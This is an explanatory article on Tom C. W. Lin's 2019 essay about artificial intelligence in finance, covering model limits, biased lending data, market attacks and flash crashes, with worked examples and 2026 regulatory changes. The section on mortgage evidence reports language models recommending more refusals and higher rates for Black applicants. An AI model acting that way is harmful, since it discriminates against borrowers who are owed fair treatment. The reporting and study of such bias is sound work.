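# Tom C. W. Lin's "Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law" (2019)

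## The essay and its argument

Tom C. W. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law* (2019) is a 21-page essay about software that trades, lends, measures risk and gives advice in the financial industry, and the dangers of relying on it too heavily. Lin, a law professor at Temple University, wrote it for the *Fordham Law Review*. The essay describes four kinds of risk, then three areas in which governments and firms should act.

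By 2019, computers had been taking over the work of finance for decades. In the 1990s, electronic networks began to give firms direct access to stock exchanges without a broker. Algorithmic trading, in which computer programs buy and sell, often within fractions of a second, spread along with these networks. Software also moved into banks' risk departments, lending, and the advice that firms sell to ordinary savers. American financial law had developed around human investors and bankers, and much of Lin's work concerns how poorly it fits computerized finance.

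Lin practiced law at Davis Polk & Wardwell and at the New York State Attorney General's office, according to the Temple University Beasley School of Law faculty profile, *Tom C.W. Lin*. The profile also lists an earlier post at the University of Florida and research on corporate governance, securities law and financial technology.

The essay came out of a symposium titled "Rise of the Machines", held at Fordham on 15 February 2019. Lawyers, neuroscientists and technologists discussed questions ranging from the ownership of machine-made paintings to liability for autonomous weapons. According to Fordham Law News' *The Rise of the Machines* (2019), Lin told the audience that AI had made markets more efficient but "often has the veneer of objectivity, masked by math and technology". When the papers were published, Denno and Surujnath (2019), in *Foreword*, grouped Lin's with one by Kristin Johnson,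 Frank Pasquale and Jennifer Chapman on bias in lending by financial technology firms. They presented Lin as concerned with the system as a whole and the other three with the individual borrower.

### What "financial artificial intelligence" covers

Lin uses the phrase "financial artificial intelligence" throughout without defining it, so readers must infer its meaning from the examples. In trading, Lin writes, smart machines now handle most of the world's securities (shares, bonds and similar tradable claims). In risk management, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, uses a program called Aladdin to monitor its clients' portfolios. Research departments use programs that scan breaking news for investment opportunities. Wealthfront and Betterment run automated advisers, which invest a customer's savings through a phone app at a fraction of a human adviser's fee and, Lin says, with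 comparable returns.

Lin uses "artificial intelligence" for almost any software that makes or shapes a financial decision, from trading programs that follow fixed rules to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. Other writers use the term loosely too, and Denno and Surujnath point out that it has no generally accepted definition. But such a broad label groups together programs that go wrong for different reasons. Biased training data, one of Lin's main worries, is a problem for a lending model that has learned from old loan files, but hardly at all for a trading program that follows written instructions.

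### Four risks

The first half of the essay covers dangers that Lin considers built into the technology, beginning with code. Every program works on a simplified picture of the market, and the simplifications can make it look more predictive than it is. Lin partly blames the 2008 financial crisis on too much faith in such models. Much of finance also consists of people talking to each other, in negotiations and boardrooms, and Lin wrote in 2019 that AI could not fully decipher a phrase like "it's fine". He adds in a footnote that many humans struggle with it too. The example is now outdated, since chatbots routinely handle such phrases, but his point about simplified models doesn't depend on it.

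Lin next discusses how data can lead to discrimination. If a program were given the records of white-collar workers from the 1940s to the 1970s and asked who would succeed in such jobs, he says, it would probably pick white men of a certain age, even if no one intended that. Discrimination can also occur through a proxy, a neutral-looking piece of data that stands in for a protected trait such as race. Lin therefore wants people to ask where the data came from and to keep a human involved at critical decision points.

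The third risk is attack. Lin says the threat can come from outsiders, including hostile states, criminals and competitors, or from insiders, who may be rogue employees, corporate spies or careless contractors. Software that acts on information automatically gives them all a reason to corrupt it. Lin expects more false news aimed at markets and more financial deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or documents that can move a price.

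Lin's last concern is systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads and damages the whole financial system. Regulators already worried about banks that are "too big to fail", meaning so large that a government has to rescue them. Lin suggests that a firm's databases, as well as its balance sheet, could one day make it too big to fail. Lin also coins names for two other dangers. "Too fast to save" describes harm that spreads through markets before anyone can correct it, and "too linked to fail" describes the danger that a firm of any size can spread harm through its connections. Drawing on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which treats breakdowns as an inherent feature of complex technology, Lin predicts that "normal financial accidents" will become more common.

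### Three areas for action

In the second half, Lin discusses what should happen next. Cybersecurity is difficult because private firms control much of the infrastructure, and each has reasons to put profit ahead of the system's safety. One careful bank gains little if its suppliers and trading partners are careless, so Lin asks governments to find incentives for firms to cooperate. Many of the systems are also black boxes, which Lin defines as systems whose workings are difficult or impossible to understand, explain or audit.

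Lin fears that the firms with the most data will gain an advantage that competitors can't overcome. Google, Amazon and Facebook were facing antitrust investigations at the time, and Lin expected regulators to scrutinize the largest financial institutions similarly before long.

The third area is AI's effect on society. Lin predicts that AI will be an ally rather than an adversary to people who work in finance, though he grants that it has already eliminated many jobs. He also considers what purpose finance should serve for everyone else. Faster and cheaper finance is not necessarily fairer, so he asks regulators to modernise the system without losing sight of equal access and transparency.

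### Trust in the machine

These parts share a concern with over-reliance, which means trusting a machine's output beyond what its model and data can support. Denno and Surujnath, summarising the argument about code, described an industry that places "blind faith" in its machines. Lin does not oppose the technology, and the essay opens with its benefits, including cheaper capital for businesses and easier banking for consumers. The essay's stated subject is the harm done by artificial intelligence "and misunderstandings of it".

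This theme explains the failed risk model and the biased loan decision well, because in both cases somebody accepted an answer that deserved more doubt. It explains much less about systemic risk, which comes from the speed and interconnection of trading rather than from what anyone believes about the software. Two firms can understand their trading programs perfectly and still bring a market down if both programs sell at the same moment.

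The essay is a synthesis of existing sources, with no experiment, formal model or draft law. Lin says the aim is to explore the "larger penumbras" of risk, not to list every peril. The 107 footnotes cite law articles, popular books, official reports and a great deal of journalism, so some factual claims are better supported than others. For instance, Lin writes that banks like JPMorgan Chase have "in recent years" reportedly hired more software developers than Google or Microsoft, citing a 2014 brochure from CA Technologies, a software company.

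### Where the ideas came from

Much of the argument first appeared in *The New Investor*, Lin's 2013 article for the *UCLA Law Review*. There he described the rise of "cyborg finance", a financial industry whose main players are part human and part machine. "Too fast to save" and "too linked to fail" also date from that article, where Lin illustrated them at greater length than in the 2019 essay.

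Traders already valued speed so highly that one company was laying a $300 million cable under the Atlantic to make trades five milliseconds faster. Lin worried that people, as well as programs, could now do damage at that speed. In 2008 a single trader at the French bank Société Générale built up $69 billion in unauthorised positions, and unwinding them cost the bank about $7 billion. Lin admitted that this could have happened when trading was done on paper, but thought it would have taken longer and needed more people's approval.

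Lin's example of the danger of connection is Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund with fewer than two hundred employees. When its bets went bad in 1998, the losses threatened several investment banks, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue with the industry's money. Neither this case nor his example for speed depended on artificial intelligence in any strict sense. They are better evidence for the dangers of speed and connection than for the dangers of AI, and Lin accordingly claims later only that AI makes existing dangers worse.

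The 2013 article also explains more clearly the reasoning behind the first risk, the limits of code. Lin takes from the economist Frank Knight a distinction between risk, which people can express as a probability, and uncertainty, which they cannot measure. A model can deal with risk, but according to Lin, some financial engineers treated uncertainty as though it were risk and smoothed out irregularities in their data to make the mathematics work. Lin was still hopeful, concluding that the future contest would be among humans with machines rather than between humans and machines. The 2019 essay reworks that idea in its passage on AI as an ally.

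Lin took the argument to a regulator the following year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, had held a roundtable on cybersecurity in March 2014 and asked for comments. Lin (2014), in *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable*, made four points:

- Cyber threats to fast, connected markets can create the two new systemic risks.
- Many financial choices now come from human-machine hybrids that fit badly into traditional securities regulation.
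- Firms need incentives, as well as penalties, to improve their defences quickly.
- Private regulation should do more to support the government's.

Lin's articles *The New Investor* and *The New Financial Industry* include ten principles for regulators, such as "slow down" and "trust but verify". The 2019 essay has no comparable list and is less practical in that respect.

The essay's main addition is its treatment of biased data. Discrimination appears neither in the four points to the SEC nor among the subjects Lin named in the abstract of *The New Investor*. In the 2019 essay, it is one of the four central risks. Lin could by then draw on a literature that had largely appeared since those earlier works, including Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*.

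Lin's argument about competition also changed. In 2013, he attributed the advantage to speed, talent and money. Rich firms could rent space beside an exchange's computers, saving about a millisecond for every hundred miles of distance eliminated, and he cited an estimate that only about 400 of 20,000 American trading firms did high-frequency trading. In 2019, he attributed the advantage to data. This is arguably a harder problem, because a rival can rent a faster connection but cannot easily buy thirty years of another bank's customer records.

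### Early readers

The essay reached Congress within weeks. On 6 December 2019, a task force of the House of Representatives held a hearing on how AI would affect capital markets and financial jobs. The majority staff's background memo, the House Financial Services Committee's *Robots on Wall Street* (2019), cited Lin twice. The staff repeated his line about JPMorgan's software developers as an example of the new work that automation can create. Lin had used it to show that big banks were turning into technology companies and might need the same antitrust scrutiny. The line came from a vendor's 2014 brochure, but the memo presented it as a statement about recent hiring.

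The second citation supports the sentence that "some experts" see AI as an ally to humans. In the same memo, that sentence follows an estimate that AI and related technologies would eliminate 200,000 banking jobs in a decade. Lin's own view was less reassuring than the quotation suggests: that same month, in *Implications of Financial Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary for an Oxford University law blog, he warned that the transition "may not be easy or successful for many individuals".

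Deborah Denno, who had organised the symposium, highlighted the essay's treatment of bias. In an interview with Derrow in *The Long Arm of AI*, she credited Lin with showing how facts such as where customers live and where their children go to school can distort a lending program. The essay mentions such proxies only in a passing phrase in the text and a quotation in a footnote.

In 2021, five federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, asked the public about banks' use of AI. Von Struensee (2021) replied in *Comments of Susan Von Struensee, JD, MPH* with a three-page restatement of the essay's four risks and three areas for action, much of it in Lin's words, and attached the complete essay.

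## Risk models and lending data: the limits of code

Lin's first risk rests on the strong claim that human unpredictability is "beyond precise mathematical modeling", so no program can fully capture a market. His main example is the 2008 financial crisis. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who found nothing in the leading models to suggest that such a collapse was possible.

A common risk measure at banks in those years was value at risk, the level that a portfolio's losses should stay below on, for example, 99 trading days out of 100. Banks often estimate it from past prices, so several years of rising house prices make mortgage investments look safe. It also doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the hundredth day, so it was a mistake to treat it as a worst case. A bank with a value at risk of $50 million might lose $60 million that day, or $6 billion.

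### The stock funds of August 2007

Lin cites Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) as a source for the 2008 crisis, but the paper concerns a different event. It studies hedge funds that used computer models to pick stocks. These funds lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007, although the wider market barely moved on the first two bad days. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry lost 5% to 30% that month. Most of the worst-hit funds were "market-neutral". For each dollar of shares they bought, they sold another dollar short, which means they borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should then mostly cancel out.

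Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Every day, the program buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

weight of a share = −(its return − the average return) ÷ number of shares

With three shares that returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the weights are −1%, 0 and +1%, so the purchases and short sales balance. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses when they keep moving the same way. This happens when a large fund has to sell in a hurry, so losses in the simulation are a sign of forced selling. The simulated strategy lost heavily in August 2007 but showed no stress in August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing.

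From this, Khandani and Lo inferred a likely sequence. At least one large fund, perhaps short of cash because of losses on credit investments, closed its stock positions very quickly. This pushed down the prices of shares it sold and pushed up the prices of shorted shares it bought back. Other funds with similar models held many of the same positions, so they lost on both sides. They then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Prices largely reversed on Friday 10 August, and the funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to place the start earlier, with a 45-minute sell-off on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

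This case does not neatly support a point about the limits of code. Khandani and Lo tentatively attributed the losses less to faulty algorithms than to a sudden sale. The case fits at least as well with Lin's separate warning about losses that spread between similar programs.

Still, few managers knew how many competitors held the same shares, and falling profits had led funds to borrow more to keep their returns up. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of a swing. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss of even seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years of trading, so several much larger ones in a week mean that the bell curve was the wrong model. But the information the models lacked, about other people's holdings and debts, was fairly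 ordinary. It was hard to get, but it could be expressed mathematically.

### A worthless rule that looks profitable

Lin also warns that models can look more predictive than they are. He cites *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), which shows how easily this happens with backtests, simulations of how an investment rule would have performed on past prices. Investors often judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe government bond, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A rule that beats government bonds by 10% a year, with yearly swings of about 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

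A worthless trading rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck moves the measured ratio up or down. With *y* years of data, the typical error is 1/√*y*, or about 0.447 for five years. Suppose a researcher tests 45 independent, worthless rules on five years of data and keeps the best. On average, the highest of 45 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.24 typical errors above zero, and 2.24 × 0.447 is 1.0. The researcher should therefore expect the chosen rule to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest and zero afterwards. With two years of data, testing seven rules is enough to expect the same result.

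Bailey and colleagues also generated 1,000 days of random prices and tested 8,800 versions of a rule for trading on a set day each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A statistical check gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, because the check did not adjust for the other 8,799 versions. If prices tend to swing back after a run in one direction, the rule with the best backtest tends to lose money later.

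Lin attributes misleading models to oversimplified assumptions, but a backtest misleads when a researcher tries many versions of a rule and reports only the best one. A more complicated rule makes this worse because it has more settings to try, so a lucky result is easier to find. Investors can guard against the error by asking how many versions the researcher tried and insisting on a longer record. Bailey and colleagues suspected that many published backtests were misleading for this reason, although they did not measure how many.

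### Uncertainty and ability

Lin's passage on code combines two claims that need separate tests. One is Frank Knight's point that some uncertainty has no measurable probability. The other is that machines lack certain human abilities, such as working out what somebody means by "it's fine".

Lin's claim about what machines can do no longer holds, because chatbots now cope with such phrases. Lin did hedge, writing that machines were "thus far" unable to handle human communication consistently. But a warning based on what machines cannot yet do needs regular checking, and a bank that still relied on this one would be out of date.

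Knight's point still holds because it concerns the world, not the machine. A program that followed every word and gesture in a boardroom might still be unable to predict next year's merger if the directors themselves don't yet know they will want one. In *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, Magnuson (2020), a law professor at Texas A&M University, gives a more specific reason why markets are hard to predict. The paper contrasts markets with cancer screening, where the patient either has cancer or does not. A company's market value is "not so much a fact as a belief", since it depends on what other investors think. Patterns also disappear once people act on them. If everyone knew that shares would rise 10% next year, they would buy now, and the rise would come early.

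Lin claims that models can never capture markets "perfectly", but they can still be useful, as imperfect weather forecasts are. The important questions for a bank are how wrong its model could be and whether anyone has planned for that.

### Why people defer to a model

Lin describes over-reliance as a kind of naivety, in which people are dazzled by "fantastical" machines. Magnuson, who cites Lin's essay as related work, offers a better explanation. He argues that the main danger of AI in finance is that it will magnify human error, not that it will surpass human intelligence.

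Some of the errors come from the data. A program trained on share prices from 1995 to 2000 might well have rated internet companies as excellent investments, just before many of them collapsed. Other errors come from overfitting, where a program treats chance patterns in its data as general rules. Magnuson gives the example of a program trained only on Apple and Kodak, which might predict that companies beginning with "A" do well and those beginning with "K" go bankrupt.

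People then give the results too much weight, even when they know about these flaws. They anchor on the program's number, so a manager who disagrees with it tends to adjust it only slightly. Even sceptical managers may defer to the program, because they can blame it if they follow it and lose money, but would have to justify a loss after overriding it. Magnuson draws mainly on general psychology, not on observations of bankers using AI, so this is more a well-founded prediction than a finding. He also concedes in a footnote that relying on a machine may be an improvement if the people are more biased than it is.

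### Lin's two tests for data

Lin asks people to examine both the application of biased data and its context, meaning when, where, why and how somebody produced it. His example of white-collar records from the 1940s to the 1970s fails the test of context because the records show whom employers of that period hired and promoted, but contain little information about the abilities of the people they turned away.

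Application means what people do with the output. Lin imagines a program that recommends higher interest rates for veterans and certain minorities without considering the social and moral consequences. This problem differs from the hiring records because the recommendation could rest on accurate data. Even if veterans did default more often in some set of loans, a lender would still have to decide whether charging them more was acceptable, and better data can't settle that question. The law also treats the two groups differently, since the main US statute on credit discrimination covers race but not veteran status.

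An invented example shows how a proxy works. A bank has records of 100 past applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B, with identical finances. Its loan officers approved 80 from Group A and 40 from Group B. Most of Group A lives in the North of the city and most of Group B in the South, but within each group the officers approved the same share of applicants from both areas. The bank deletes the group column and trains a program on the remaining data. The program approves applicants from any area where officers approved more than half.

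| Area | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Officers approved | Program's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 76 of 100 | Approve all |
| South | 10 | 90 | 44 of 100 | Refuse all |

Given 200 new applicants with the same profile, the program approves 90 from Group A and 10 from Group B. The gap has doubled from 40 percentage points to 80, although the program has no information about anyone's group. The strict cut-off causes much of this gap. If the bank instead held a lottery that approved 76% of applicants from the North and 44% from the South, the gap would be about 26 points. No bank lends by lottery, but the comparison shows why how a program is applied matters as well as context.

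Asking Lin's questions about context would have exposed the fault at the start, because the records contain the officers' decisions, not whether borrowers repaid. Switching to repayment records would only partly help, since the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Evidence from mortgages

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for such gaps in American mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. The companies charge for the guarantee mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers who match on both pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain a difference in their interest rates. Black and Latino borrowers paid more than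 comparable white borrowers. The team estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year across these and government-insured loans. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had gaps similar to those of other lenders on the guaranteed loans, and smaller gaps on some government-insured loans.

These loans were made before banks could use chatbots to assess credit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, first circulated in 2024, Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues tested how language models would evaluate mortgage applications. They varied the stated race and credit score on 1,000 real applications to make 6,000 versions. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than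 a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the model to avoid bias, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank.

That is an encouraging result for such a simple fix, but the experiment gave the models each applicant's race directly. An instruction to ignore race may be less effective when the only clue to race is an address. The models are also several generations old now, and they were general-purpose systems, not a lender's own software.

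### The law in 2026

It is now disputed whether a result like the one in the table is illegal in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, long contained an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could break the law if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender could not justify it, even if nobody intended harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The test dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center.

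On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July. By then the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission dropped such claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

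This is close to a worst case for Lin's second risk. He stresses that a program can discriminate without ill intent, and a search for intent is unlikely to catch this. The bank in the example could point to the deleted column as proof of good faith. Under the old test, it would have had to justify its use of neighbourhoods.

Opponents of the rule have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which argues that the rule increases the risk from lenders' algorithms, sued in Washington in May with three other plaintiffs. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

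The plaintiffs in the Washington case contend that the statute permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no power to remove them. The agency reads the statute as banning only intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the agency could well win, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. In 2015, however, the Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

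The European Union's AI Act treats software that judges a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for bias and build the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits and override its output, and must stay alert to "automation bias", the Act's term for over-reliance. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

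### What a human safeguard would need

The European duty resembles Lin's proposal that firms include humans "as safeguards in critical decision points". Lin does not say what those humans should do. In the example, a loan officer who reviewed a single refusal from the South would see a low score and nothing about race. If Magnuson is right about anchoring, the officer would probably accept the score. People are also not a neutral check on machines, since the bias in the example came from loan officers.

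The pattern is visible only when someone compares approvals by group across all 200 applicants. That comparison requires data on race, which American lenders are generally not allowed to collect for loans other than mortgages, so an auditor often has to estimate it. A second signature on each refusal probably would not have stopped the bank's program, but an auditor with the full record and the authority to change the cut-off could have.

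## A false tweet and a flash crash: speed and connection

An auditor can review lending decisions months later and still correct some of the harm, but Lin's third and fourth risks, attack and systemic risk, often leave much less time to respond.

### The Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major news agency. They falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% within three minutes. AP staff and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost all of the loss within a few more minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility.

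Lin puts the momentary loss at $136 billion and says it happened when AI programs traded on the bogus news. The figure is the fall in total market value of shares, so most of the loss was only on paper. Investors who didn't trade that afternoon lost almost nothing. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and the people who bought from them made matching gains.

Lin's explanation is plausible, but he cites only one newspaper article for it. Some trading programs already scanned news and social media in 2013. Others tracked only prices and would have sold because the market was falling. Three minutes is also long enough for a person to read a tweet and sell. The case is good evidence that false news can move a market quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

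Lin worries about insiders as well as outside attackers, and thinks automation makes insiders more dangerous because millions of dollars can now move in a fraction of a second. He cites a 2014 IBM report that attributed 95% of data breaches to human error. The AP hack combined an outside attack with insiders' mistakes, since it followed deceptive emails to the agency's staff. The AP isn't a financial firm, so a bank with perfect security would still have been exposed to this attack.

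Lin expected financial deepfakes to become more common, and a well-known case came four years after the essay. On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. One account that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. News reports from that day described a fall of about 0.3% or less in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a recovery within minutes. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a 0.3% fall comes to about $105 billion. Some later reports put the market loss at $500 billion, but that would have required a fall of about 1.4%.

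The image moved prices less than the text-only tweet had in 2013, likely in part because the tweet came from the AP's real account. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that an attacker may gain more from a trusted source than from a convincing picture.

The AI that a firm installs to save time can give attackers another way into its systems. Lin writes that many of the more sophisticated attempts to manipulate and disrupt markets already target firms' own AI.

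### The crash of 6 May 2010

The essay's best-documented case of systemic risk involved no attack on a firm's computers. Share prices had been unsteady all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, and selling it can protect a shareholder against a fall in the market.

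The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets. Their joint report did not name the seller, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, a financial planning and investment company in Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

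The seller used a program with a simple rule, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes from the joint report. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 20,000, and 9,000 after a minute in which it traded 100,000.

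Under the rule, heavy trading counts as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold a position for long. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the rule required faster selling although few new buyers had arrived. The mutual fund company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, a number that had once taken it more than five hours to sell.

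By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In roughly the last half-second, the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%. Some of the final sales came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

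A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to act when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. It then held a short auction to find a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to rise.

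### How the crash spread to shares

Individual shares fared worse over a quarter of an hour. When E-minis became cheap compared with the shares in the index, some traders bought the contracts and sold the shares to profit from the difference. This normally keeps prices in line, but here it spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner described widespread disruption within minutes and said there was no single culprit.

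Many firms that usually bought and sold shares throughout the day had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so staff could check what was happening. Each firm had a sensible reason to do this, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids, as low as one cent, that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back near normal.

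Evidence on the fast programs is more precise for the futures market, where Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account's trades and compared 6 May with the three days before it. High-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, although slower intermediaries did. The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too small to absorb an order for 75,000. Much of the problem therefore came from firms with little capacity for risk behaving in ordinary ways, rather than from a sudden change in their programs.

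Lin's phrase "too linked to fail" fits this crash because the seller was a mutual fund company, not a giant bank. In 2015, American authorities charged an even smaller participant, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty the next year, but economists dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

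"Too fast to save" only partly fits the flash crash. The last drop was much too fast for a person to stop, but a computer stopped it. The exchanges also cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, which helped investors in the most extreme trades but not someone who sold at 59% below it. Prices recovered the same afternoon, and the crash did not cause a wider financial crisis. It also required no machine learning, since the selling program followed a simple, fixed rule.

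### Databases and normal accidents

Lin gives no example of a firm whose databases could make it too big to fail, but BlackRock's risk program Aladdin shows how this might happen. If Aladdin stopped working, clients could be unable to track their own risks even if BlackRock were financially sound. A conventional rescue, in which a government refills a bank's reserves, could not solve this because money can't recreate a lost database.

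In predicting more "normal financial accidents," Lin adapts the theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next because there is little slack. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

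Lin supports the prediction by citing long outages at the two largest American stock exchanges. On 22 August 2013, the system that published prices for all Nasdaq-listed shares received more data than it could handle, and a software flaw stopped the backup from taking over. Trading in those shares halted everywhere for about three hours. On 8 July 2015, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for more than three and a half hours after a faulty software update. The second outage did much less harm because investors could still trade the same shares on other exchanges.

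Perrow's idea of coupling explains the difference. In 2013 every exchange relied on one source of prices, while in 2015 there were ready substitutes. Lin mentions complexity but leaves out coupling, the half of the theory that is more useful to a regulator because it suggests a remedy. Two outages also can't show that accidents are becoming more frequent. Lin would need a count over many years, adjusted for the growth in trading.

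### Can people override the machines?

Later in the essay, Lin writes that humans can override their smart machines "in many situations", a claim that can be tested against the timings of these four events.

| Event | How long the trouble lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini crash, 2010 | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale, with a final plunge of half a second | Automatic five-second pause |
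| AP tweet, 2013 | About three minutes of falling prices | Denials by people, then new buying |
| Nasdaq outage, 2013 | About three hours | Repairs and a restart by staff |
| New York Stock Exchange outage, 2015 | More than three and a half hours | Repairs and a restart by staff |

People coped with the outages because they had time to respond while the market was stopped. They also had time to correct the false tweet, although some investors had already sold. In 2010, nobody could have reacted within the last half-second, but staff at the mutual fund company had 13 minutes to switch off their program. They left it running, and it kept selling after the pause as prices rose. They had enough time to act, but it was hard to see from inside one firm that a routine order was harming the whole market.

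Human checks can even make a crash worse, as they did when firms paused their systems to consult their staff. The most effective decisions, such as setting the six-point limit in Chicago, were ones people had made in advance. A price limit on the original sell order might have helped too. Lin's remark is true, but an override that depends on someone reacting in the moment is weak protection against a fast crash.

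### Would AI make a crisis worse?

The programs of 2010 followed narrow instructions, so that year's flash crash is only indirect evidence about modern AI. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), the economists Danielsson and Uthemann use a mathematical model to study what more capable systems might do. Each investor in the model must either "run", by selling or withdrawing money, or "stay". A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches the system's resilience, θ. If θ is 0.35, for instance, the system fails when 35% of investors run.

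An investor who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays *c* and receives *b* if there is no crisis. An investor on the borderline between running and staying treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that this share stays below the system's resilience, θ, is then θ, so the expected gain from staying is *b*θ − *c*. This is zero when θ = *c*/*b*. If staying costs 1 and pays 2, a system with a resilience below 0.5 will suffer a run.

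Danielsson and Uthemann then add speed. An AI investor who tries to run always gets out in time, but a human succeeds only with probability *p*. If μ is the share of investors who are AI, the threshold below which a crisis occurs becomes:

θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and humans get out 60% of the time. With no AI investors, the threshold is 0.30. If half the investors are AI, it rises to 0.40. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case but collapse in the second, even though its finances are the same. Fast investors take out more money before the system fails, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to leave early.

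Two other mechanisms make investors act alike. Better information removes much of the doubt that would otherwise lead some to run and others to stay, so almost everyone runs or almost nobody does. Shared data can coordinate AI systems without any agreement between them. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer but extreme events worse. They doubt that human supervisors can keep up, and think competition will push firms to remove them.

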